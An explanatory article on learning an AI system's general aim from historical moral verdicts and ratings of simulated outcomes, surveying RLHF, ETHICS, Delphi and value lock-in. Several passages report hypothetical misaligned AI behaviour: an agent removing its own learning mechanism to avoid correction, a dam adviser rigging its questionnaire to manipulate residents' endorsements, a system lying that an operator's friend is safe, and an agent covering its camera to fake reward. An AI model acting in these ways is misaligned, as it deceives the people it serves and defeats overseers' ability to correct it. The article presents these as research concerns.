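# Learning an AI system's general aim from historical moral judgements and simulated outcomes

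## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data instead of working from a goal that its designers wrote by hand. Most of this work deals with one task at a time. Some researchers propose learning a general aim, which could guide a system in every situation, from two sources. The first is the long record of moral judgements people have made about past events, found in court rulings, histories and opinion surveys. The second is the judgements people make when shown a simulation of where an action would lead. When asking people would take too long, a model can predict their answers.

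Different authors have worked out different parts of the proposal, and each part builds on the one before. For example, a river town might ask an AI system whether to build a dam.

1. The designers gather verdicts that people have already passed on earlier dams, evictions and floods, and fit a value model to them. A value model is a learned function that takes a description of an act or outcome and returns how good people would judge it.
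2. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, runs forward the years after each option: a dam, a line of levees, nothing at all.
3. Evaluators look at these simulated outcomes and rate them. They may be residents, outsiders, or models that imitate either.
4. An aggregation rule turns the ratings, which will disagree, into one score for each option.
5. The system recommends, or carries out, the option with the highest score.

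The final scores amount to a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes utility functions and their equivalents as a central tool of most machine learning, but warns that they cause problems when someone has several independent goals and no common measure for them. Cheap electricity and an undisturbed cemetery seem to be two such goals.

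### Why not write the goal down?

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a goal that mentions only some features of the world leaves the others unconstrained, and the highest-scoring plan tends to push those to an extreme. Its example is a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The town would have the same problem if it instead wrote its goal as "as much power as possible, as few floods as possible", because that leaves out the fish, the wells downstream and the families who live in the valley.

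Soares also gives an example from real hardware, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm produced a design that used the circuit board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experimenters had not considered radio reception. Banning an unwanted solution afterwards is of limited help, because the objective stays the same and the search moves to the nearest solution that the ban does not cover.

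A longer sentence would help only if people could say what belongs in it. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from the observation that no satisfactory definition of human values exists. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that philosophers do not agree on how to define "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in code.

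Soares suggests addressing this problem by training on examples, as engineers did for image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it. He imagines a system that builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes and takes the action with the best-rated one, while labelled examples keep adjusting the ratings. This is the basic structure of the chain described above, and he finds several weaknesses in it.

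Examples can teach a system the wrong lesson. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day. Similarly, if every dam that people approved of came with cash for those it displaced, a value model might learn that only the cash matters. The system should notice where it lacks examples and ask about those cases, but Soares doubts that it would ask the right questions in the right order. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest.

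The labels must also keep their meaning when the world model changes. If programmers label outcomes by how much diamond they contain, counting carbon atoms, and the system then switches to a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon and rate every outcome the same. "Home" or "consent" would be harder to translate into the new model than carbon.

If a system already rates some bad outcome highly and predicts that more training would lower the rating, it has a reason to remove its own learning mechanism. Soares wanted systems that rate such an action poorly from the start, a property called corrigibility, and wrote in 2015 that no complete proposal for such a system existed.

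### An agent that is unsure which utility function is right

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) had given the idea a mathematical form four years earlier. Dewey argued against using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewards, as a basis for very intelligent systems. Such an agent maximises the reward it expects to receive, which differs from what people want. In Petersen's illustration, an agent rewarded for seeing piles of paperclips could tape a photograph of paperclips over its camera.

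Dewey's alternative is to give the agent, in a phrase that the LessWrong wiki entry *value learning* quotes, "a pool of possible utility functions", together with a probability for each one that depends on what the agent has observed. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a possible course of events, and P(h | a) is its probability if the agent takes action a. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions U and weights the score each gives to h by the probability, given h, that U is the right one.

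Suppose there are two candidates in the dam case. U1 gives most weight to power and flood safety, and U2 gives most weight to the people of the valley. To keep the arithmetic short, each option has one certain outcome. The scores are invented.

| Option | Score under U1 | Score under U2 | Average if U1 has probability 0.70 | Average if U1 has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | −20 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
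| Levees | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

An agent that acted on its best guess, U1, would build the dam in both cases. Dewey's agent builds levees when the probability of U1 is 0.70, because the small chance of a grave wrong outweighs the more likely gain. It switches to the dam only when more evidence raises that probability above about 0.85, and its decision rule stays the same throughout.

What the agent learns then depends on what counts as evidence, which Dewey leaves to the designer to specify. His agents can learn any utility function given such a specification. Petersen, following Bostrom, calls this specification the value criterion. In Bostrom's example, the criterion is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent's final goal stays the same while it improves its guesses about what the envelope contains. On this reading, recorded verdicts and ratings of simulations are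 evidence about the values in the envelope, and someone still has to specify whose values those are.

Bostrom also judged the scheme "wildly computationally intractable", as Petersen reports, since it sums over all utility functions and all histories. An agent whose goal depends on evidence may also have a reason to tamper with that evidence. The dam adviser, for example, could word its questionnaire so that residents endorse whatever is easiest to build. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some kinds of agent have this incentive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. According to the essay *Value learners & wireheading*, the difference depends on how the agent is set up. If the probabilities over utility functions behave properly, the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a convenient one. If the designers instead supply a starting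 utility function and rules for revising it, the system can drift in directions they did not foresee.

### All of human values, or what one task needs

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two meanings of "an AI that learns what I want". In the ambitious sense, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In the narrow sense, it learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding others. An AI advising a town council on a dam would need only to learn what the council wants from a feasibility study if its task were narrow. Ambitious learning would require it to learn how to weigh the interests of residents not yet born against those of current pensioners,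 and Christiano doubts that people have settled views on many such questions.

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah makes the first definition more precise. The system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it, with the hope of doing better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah offers this as a way to *define* good behaviour and sets aside whether anyone could compute it. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and record what they do.

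In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that someone with different memories is a different person with different values, so the experiment could not recover one complete utility function. Shah replied that if this is so, no method can find a true human utility function. The reader then suggested first learning how people want to work out their values, and then taking values only from lives that went that way. Shah answered that this still assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. They did not settle the question, and the same worry applies to any scheme that puts a judge inside a vivid simulated future, because the simulation may change the judge.

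In his companion essay *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defines narrow value learning as getting the behaviour people want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. He counts nearly all existing work on learning preferences as narrow. The domain can widen gradually, from someone's taste in food to their life goals, and at its widest, narrow value learning comes close to ambitious value learning.

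Christiano thinks the narrow kind could go further than it appears to. People have some clear goals that are means to others, such as keeping effective control of the AI systems they use, and a system could pursue those with all its ingenuity. It could also learn enough to keep human deliberation free of obvious errors, so that "good" might come to mean whatever people judge good after long deliberation. He concedes that it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious approach solves the problem in the end. A general aim is ambitious by definition, but each recorded verdict concerns only one case, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from such narrow evidence to a general aim.

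### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One part of the chain is in everyday use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is a value model that learns from human comparisons and is then used to train another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 in three steps.

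First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Contractors preferred the final model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

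The reward model usually rests on a formula known as Bradley-Terry, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full. Each option has a hidden strength, people's choices reflect the strengths with some noise, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

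If the reward model scores a levee plan at 2.0 and a dam plan at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 judges in 100 would choose the levees. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the judge picks the levees and 1.70 if the judge picks the dam. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as it can.

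The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 0.82, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both plans are good or both are terrible. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. If 60 out of 100 residents want levees, the fitted difference is about 0.41, whether the town is mildly undecided or split into two bitterly opposed camps.

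Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of "human values". Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several stages in training language models, concerned largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The success of RLHF is good evidence that a model can learn to please a known group of judges on familiar kinds of request, but much weaker evidence about moral aims.

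Of the links in the chain, RLHF supplies a working value model and a working way to act on it. In this standard form it has no world model; contractors judge the text of an answer, and nobody simulates what happens to the user who follows it. In separate experiments, researchers have also fitted models to recorded moral verdicts, collected ratings of simulated consequences and tried out rules for combining conflicting judgements. Dewey's agent, ambitious value learning and Bill Hibbard's design for having people rate simulated futures exist only on paper. Nobody appears to have combined all the links in one system.

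### What people judge, what they would judge, and what is right

"What people value" can mean several things, which could lead to different decisions about the dam. A system could follow the town's literal instructions or the intention behind them. It could follow the preferences that residents' behaviour reveals, or those they would have if they were well informed and reasoned clearly. It could serve their interests, meaning what is in fact good for them. Or it could act on values, meaning what it morally ought to do by the standards of a person or a society. Each of these can go wrong in its own way. Valley families who have been poor all their lives may ask for very little because they don't expect more. Well-informed people may still want to harm a neighbour. A dam might benefit most of the town and still wrong the people it drives out.

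Three questions recur for a scheme that learns from judgements. The first is what people judge, which records and surveys can answer, but only for people who left a record.

Simulated outcomes are meant to show what people would judge if they were better informed. A resident who has seen the reservoir fill with silt, for example, may change their mind about the dam. The method is only as good as what the simulation shows. Soares describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system abandons the friend, reports that the friend is safe, and spends the savings on the operator, who is delighted. He also sees a problem with using a powerful system to find the arguments that would change people's minds. A search for the most persuasive argument may turn up one that is invalid but irresistible, and asking people whether it is valid won't help, because it has already persuaded them.

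Data about people's opinions can't establish what is right, because everyone in a town could approve of flooding a valley and still be mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for people to be mistaken about. A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, since in practice a system can only follow somebody's beliefs about what is right, but the designer does have to decide whose beliefs to follow. Soares asks whether children, animals, future people and past people count. The question about past people matters more than usual here, because many of the recorded moral judgements come from people who have died.

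## Learning a value model from recorded moral judgements

The first step in the dam example was to fit a value model to verdicts that people had already given. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of record, using much the same procedure each time. They collect cases paired with verdicts, such as "the company moved the families out without notice" paired with "wrong". They then represent each case in a form a computer can use, once hand-coded features and now usually plain text. Finally, they train a model to predict the verdict from the case and test it on cases left out of the training.

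Given a description of a case, s, the model assigns a probability p(j | s) to each possible verdict, j. Training penalises the model for giving the recorded verdict a low probability, using the same logarithmic penalty used to train reward models in RLHF. When a record compares two cases instead of judging one, researchers can use the Bradley-Terry formula.

Most recent projects take a language model already trained to predict words across a huge body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the labelled cases. A good test score may therefore result as much from the earlier text as from the verdicts. The score also measures agreement with the particular people who supplied the verdicts, on cases that resemble the training cases.

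### Engineers' ethics opinions and a children's comic

Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, an early system from around 2000, drew on the opinions of the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The board considers cases such as an engineer whose client wants a safety defect kept quiet, and explains which provisions of the society's code apply. A user of SIROCCO described a new case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program retrieved similar past cases and the code provisions that seemed relevant, and McLaren compared its suggestions with what the board had cited. SIROCCO left the verdict to the user, so it was not a value model in the full sense. Its records included the board's reasons, which most later datasets lack, but someone had to encode every case by hand.

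In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took moral judgements from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled everything Gallant did as acceptable and everything Goofus did as unacceptable, so nobody had to judge each sentence separately, and the judges were in effect the people who made the strip.

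The team trained on half of the sentences and tested on the other half. BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before fine-tuning and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people who tried the task scored 81.8%. BERT's higher score doesn't show that it understood manners better than they did, because their instructions asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, a slightly different question, and only the model had trained on hundreds of other panels.

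Frazier and colleagues then tried the models on other stories without further training. On 555 plot points from *Plotto*, a handbook for fiction writers from the 1920s, the fine-tuned BERT scored 74.1%. The reported precision and recall imply that roughly three-quarters of the plot points had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored about the same. BERT's answers still carried some information about the labels, with a correlation of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 445 sentences from science-fiction summaries, another model, XLNet, scored 73.1%, compared with about 62% for always giving the more common label. With some training on the new stories, the best scores rose to 83.8% and 87.4%.

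The researchers cut *Plotto* from 1,462 entries to 900 by removing overtly racist or misogynistic plot points and by manual selection. They also used only recent strips from the comic, because its conventions had changed since the 1940s. In both cases they made moral choices before training the model.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) raised BERT's accuracy to 94.05% in a follow-up, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, which used a larger share of the sentences for training. A model that detects whether a text sounds positive or negative scored only 62.46%, so positive wording alone does not reliably predict the verdict. The fine-tuned models still struggled with cases that mix good and bad behaviour. In one, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera, and apologises. Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, but the example can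 have only one label.

Al Nahian and colleagues also wanted the model to identify the principle behind each verdict, from a list of 27 such as "be responsible". Crowd workers often chose different principles for the same panel, so the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label the panels and asked people to check a sample. The checkers accepted at least one of GPT-4o's two suggested principles in 93% of cases, and both in 61%. The researchers then trained a model on these labels. It named the leading principle only 52.9% of the time, even though they gave it information on whether the act followed or broke a norm, so the principle behind a verdict seems much harder to predict than the verdict itself.

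### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) covers much more than children's manners. Its dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the examples.

- In the justice part, a model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable.
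- The deontology part, about duties, asks whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility holds up. "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a fair reason to refuse to walk it, and "the neighbours don't walk their dog" is not.
- For virtue ethics, the model decides whether a character trait fits what someone did.
- The utilitarianism part has pairs of events, and the model gives each event a score that should be higher for the more pleasant one.
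- Commonsense morality asks whether the narrator clearly should not have done something.

The researchers wanted cases with clear answers. They had other workers relabel the examples and dropped those with low agreement. They also avoided topics such as capital punishment and mercy killing. For longer stories, they used a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filter would have excluded a case like the dam, where the town was evenly split.

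The results below are for models from 2020. Each cell gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test, then on a hard test from which the researchers removed many examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarianism | Average of all five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| GPT-3, given a few examples | 73.3 / 66.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 39.3 / 32.3 |
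| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4 / 63.4 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1 / 59.0 | 81.9 / 67.4 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

The averages are low partly because, in three of the parts, a model earned credit only if it classified a whole group of related examples correctly. The drop on the hard test is more worrying. RoBERTa's score on commonsense morality fell from 90.4% to 63.4%, which suggests that much of its success came from patterns in the wording.

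The utilitarianism part is closest to what a general aim would need, because it produces a number for any described state of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues examined the scores RoBERTa had learned to give. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000 scored 14.9, and winning $101,101 scored 11.5. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator having a severe car accident. A system that maximised these scores would therefore prefer extinction to the accident, even though the model ranked about four pairs in five correctly on the ordinary test.

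The models were also poor at detecting when people would disagree. The team collected about 1,000 stories on which voters were split and compared them with the clear cases. Given one disputed story and one clear one, the three models tested were less certain about the disputed story between 56% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system has to detect disagreement before it can address the separate problem of how to combine conflicting judgements.

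People in other countries may also judge the cases differently, though annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels. *JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese counterpart with about 78,000 examples across the same five areas. It also excludes examples on which the evaluators were split.

### Delphi

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known attempt to predict moral verdicts on everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. According to their journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), about 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry, a dataset on everyday conduct, and the rest from a set of short moral stories, a set on social bias and the commonsense part of ETHICS. The people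 judging were mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

Delphi takes a short description or question and returns a yes or no, or a phrase such as "it's rude". It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowd workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

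Jiang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but their other results make that doubtful. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included up to thirty worked examples. So few examples could hardly have taught it a moral sense, and it more likely learned the format of the questions and the habits of these particular raters. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, compared with 93.2% after training on all of it. Most of its ability must therefore have come from the underlying language model, which had already been trained on general text and on questions about how the everyday world works.

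The institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public soon found flaws in it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that, when asked about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Users also got it to give racist and sexist answers and to approve of genocide. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking questions.

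To measure bias more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has these rights and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, most often for poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a claim about which rights people actually have, and that claim is sometimes false. A model trained on short verdicts can't reliably tell whether the questioner means it that way.

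Its accuracy on other cultures' customs was also patchy. It returned "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, but it returned "normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

### Court decisions and statutes

Courts and legislatures also record judgements, and they have formal procedures for settling disagreements and correcting mistakes. The legal scholar John Nay argues in *Law Informs Code* (2022) that AI systems should learn societal values from law for this reason. Legislation gives a community's considered position some democratic authority, which a crowd worker's opinion lacks. Court decisions show how people apply a vague standard, such as reasonable care, to facts its writers did not foresee. In the dam case, rulings on compulsory purchase would show how judges have weighed public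 benefit against the loss of a home, and what reasons they gave.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that AI systems should understand legal concepts such as the standard of care of a reasonable person, but they point out that law and morality can differ. They cite a situation soldiers have faced, in which the laws of war might permit killing a five-year-old girl who was scouting for the Taliban. Even if the killing is lawful, it may be wrong. Breaking the law can also seem justified. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the Delphi team found that their system struggled with potentially unlawful acts. Being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but many people would excuse it in an emergency. A model that learned only from statutes would miss this exception, but learning only from crowd verdicts might lead it to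 excuse too many violations.

Law also doesn't regulate most of what ETHICS and Delphi cover, such as whether to phone a friend back. Nay's argument is therefore stronger for public decisions like the dam than for a general aim that also has to cover private life.

### Verdicts from language models without human labels

If a language model already contains most of what a moral classifier needs, researchers might be able to extract its verdicts without labelled examples. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested this on four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, small by current standards. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no RLHF or other training as assistants.

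Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, comes from earlier work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. It looks for a set of verdicts that fit together. Each case has a claim, such as "What I did was clearly wrong", and the label is true or false. The algorithm tries to maximise

Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled cases) − a penalty for contradictions

Here x_i is a case and y_i is the label the algorithm currently gives it. The first term is high when the language model can predict each label from the others. The penalty applies when, for instance, the labels rank A above B and B above A. Checking every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, proposes changes one at a time, and keeps those that raise the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck on labels that no single change would improve.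 The researchers can then fine-tune the model on its own labels.

On 2,024 cases from the Norm Bank, the labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. This was better than the companies' own chat versions of the same models, and it matched or exceeded fine-tuning on human labels. On commonsense cases from ETHICS, Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 67% to 96%. Comparing how pleasant two events are was much harder, and the same model improved only from 49% to 60%. On the human rights statements, Alizadeh and colleagues found average error rates of 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% with the new method.

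They conclude that language models have latent moral reasoning abilities that this method can bring out. The results weaken the case for collecting millions of new verdicts, at least about everyday conduct. But the researchers still checked the labels against answers from humans. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and much of the Norm Bank comes from Reddit posts, so the models may have been trained on some of the cases and people's comments on them. Part of the gain may also come from better handling of the question format, as with GPT-3 and its thirty examples.

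Coherence is also a weak guarantee, because a consistent set of verdicts can be consistently bad. A model trained only on text from another century might produce an equally coherent set with quite different contents. Alizadeh and colleagues say that the method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the model, and that human oversight remains essential. In effect, the method still draws on recorded judgements, those scattered through the training text, and nobody has chosen whose judgements they are.

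### Precedent in place of a goal

Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea of learning from the past further by giving the agent no fixed goal. The agent should instead follow past conduct that was right, an idea borrowed from common law, in which judges decide new cases by following earlier ones. Any goal or utility function is only a rough summary of that conduct. *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* is an attempt to derive such a summary.

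The derivation starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. Before seeing any evidence, the agent considers every possible policy and gives more weight to those that shorter computer programs can produce, a method known as Solomonoff induction. It then gives more weight to policies that fit the actions recorded in an actual history. If everything done in that history was right, the resulting distribution over policies contains all that the agent can know about what doing right meant in that history.

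The author then proposes scoring a possible future by treating it as if it, too, were a history of right conduct, working out its distribution over policies, and comparing that distribution with the precedent's. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A future that matched the precedent exactly would have a divergence of zero.

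The title describes the approach as failed. In an opening note, the author says that the post has many errors and links to a rewritten version, but doesn't say which step failed. The author does concede that an agent may change its policy partway through a history, so a single distribution describes the agent only approximately.

The step from similarity to utility looks like the weakest. In a much simplified version that compares actions instead of whole policies, suppose that towns that acted rightly in the past compensated displaced families 90% of the time. A future in which towns do so 50% of the time and one in which they do so 99.9% of the time both have a divergence of 0.37 from the precedent. The divergence measures the size of the change, but not whether it is an improvement or a decline. The author mentions a related worry, that such an agent might never do better than its examples,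 and leaves it for later chapters.

The scheme also depends on knowing which histories were right. The author starts from evolution and takes survival and reproduction to show that conduct was right. A reader objected that extinctions have precedents too. The author replied that every ancestor of a living organism had lived long enough to reproduce. This is true, but it only shows what helps organisms reproduce, and plenty of cruelty has done that. So ACI needs someone to label the precedents as right or wrong, just as ETHICS and Delphi do.

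### Predicting a verdict and having good values

The most thorough criticism of this line of work is Talat, Blix and colleagues' response to Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that even a perfect model of p(j | s) could only reproduce the answers of the population that supplied the data. In Francis Galton's famous example, averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight and the errors tend to cancel out. Talat and colleagues think that treating morality the same way is a category error. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some places most people share it. A model trained on verdicts from those places could learn the prejudice as a norm.

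They also found that many of the recorded verdicts were not moral ones. Delphi's answer on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, that it is bad, is health advice, and its answer on drinking coffee as a Mormon, "you shouldn't", is a religious rule. Short descriptions also leave out the setting. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and others in which people chose differently when they met a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text. A value model fitted to written cases may therefore predict badly how people would judge a vivid simulation of the dam.

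Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. Their 2025 article presents it as predicting the moral judgements of American participants, and they release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They see an advantage in learning from many people's views on simple cases, because this leaves less room for the researchers' own moral opinions. Talat and colleagues had anticipated this defence. A survey finding that 70% of people condemn something only describes their views, but a user who asks a system a new question and gets the answer "it's wrong" is being told what to do. Conflicting views are useful in a survey but become contradictions when a model has to turn them into one set of rules. The criticism seems right for any system that gives verdicts or acts on them. It would have less force if Delphi's output were an estimate of what share of people, and from which groups, would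 object.

Another reply accepts that crowd verdicts are not enough and adds moral principles to them. Jiang and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgements on many cases. He later argued that principles of justice should correct those judgements and also be tested against them. The team tried two versions. In Delphi+, they added crowd verdicts on questions the original had got wrong in public, many of them about social justice, and the failure rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid breaks a question into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on each, adds verdicts from ten explicit rules such as "do not kill", and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest conflicts. For "genocide if it creates jobs", the system can then consider the genocide separately from the jobs. This may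 prevent some absurd answers, but somebody has to choose the rules, which reintroduces the researchers' own values.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim less for ETHICS, which they built to measure a model's knowledge of ethics and describe as too small to impart that knowledge soundly. Such knowledge could later help to steer a chatbot away from repugnant answers, or restrain an agent that is pursuing some other goal. A system that can't predict that people would object to an eviction can't take the objection into account. But being able to predict an objection doesn't make a system give it any weight. Frazier and colleagues point out that anyone could swap the labels in their data and train a model that favours whatever Goofus would do. A model trained this way would need the same knowledge of manners as one trained on the original labels.

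Talat and colleagues would rather build particular safeguards than systems that make moral judgements. A seat belt, for example, protects people without a model of ethics. Their advice is good for many narrow products, but it doesn't help much with a system that has to choose between a dam and levees, because any rule for choosing will favour some people's interests over others'.

They also object that the crowd workers who judged the cases can't be held responsible for the model's new verdicts, a problem that better accuracy would not remove. The workers could answer for their own opinions, but they don't control the verdicts a model makes from them, or even know about them. An engineer who disagrees with an ethics board can read its reasons and argue with its members, but a family that loses its home partly because of a score fitted to 1.7 million answers has nobody to argue with unless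 the town council itself takes responsibility for the decision.

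## Judgements from different centuries and forecasts of moral change

Most of the verdicts in these datasets come from people alive today, and the *Goofus & Gallant* dataset excludes the older strips. Outdated verdicts are harder to avoid when a general aim is learned from the long record of human judgement. The river town's archive might hold two centuries of verdicts on evictions, and the oldest might approve of clearing a village without compensating anyone who didn't own land. A value model fitted to all of them would learn that view too. Keeping only recent verdicts would remove it, but the designers would be assuming that the present generation has no comparable blind spots, an assumption that would have been wrong for every earlier generation.

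Whether or not the dead should have a say, it is hard to tell when a judgement has really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study of how people's moral preferences about allocating kidneys vary over time, and discusses which preferences an AI system should follow when they do. A new answer may come from a considered change of mind or just from a different mood.

### How a system could entrench the values of its own time

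Value lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one period's values. Parents have always passed their mistakes on to their children, so if AI makes this worse, there must be a mechanism. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop in which language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to people, and developers train new models on what those people then write.

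Their mathematical version has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number, μ. At each step every person takes a noisy measurement of μ and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate. The adviser, in turn, combines the estimates of all the people. It gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. People treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the next round compounds the error. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate settles on μ if

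(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

and that it almost surely settles somewhere else, or nowhere, if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1.

The theorem does not give the group's final distance from μ, so the permanent error could be small. Trust also tends to fall as groups grow. The researchers suggest, for example, that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. Moral opinion may also have no μ to measure, in which case the model describes a loss of variety rather than a drift into error.

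They also ran a simulation with 100 artificial people, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. These agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which they took for an expert but which only summarised the group's own beliefs. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the result is evidence that the loop can work, but doesn't show how strong it is among real people. To study real people, they used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, so the drops are at best weak evidence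 of the loop.

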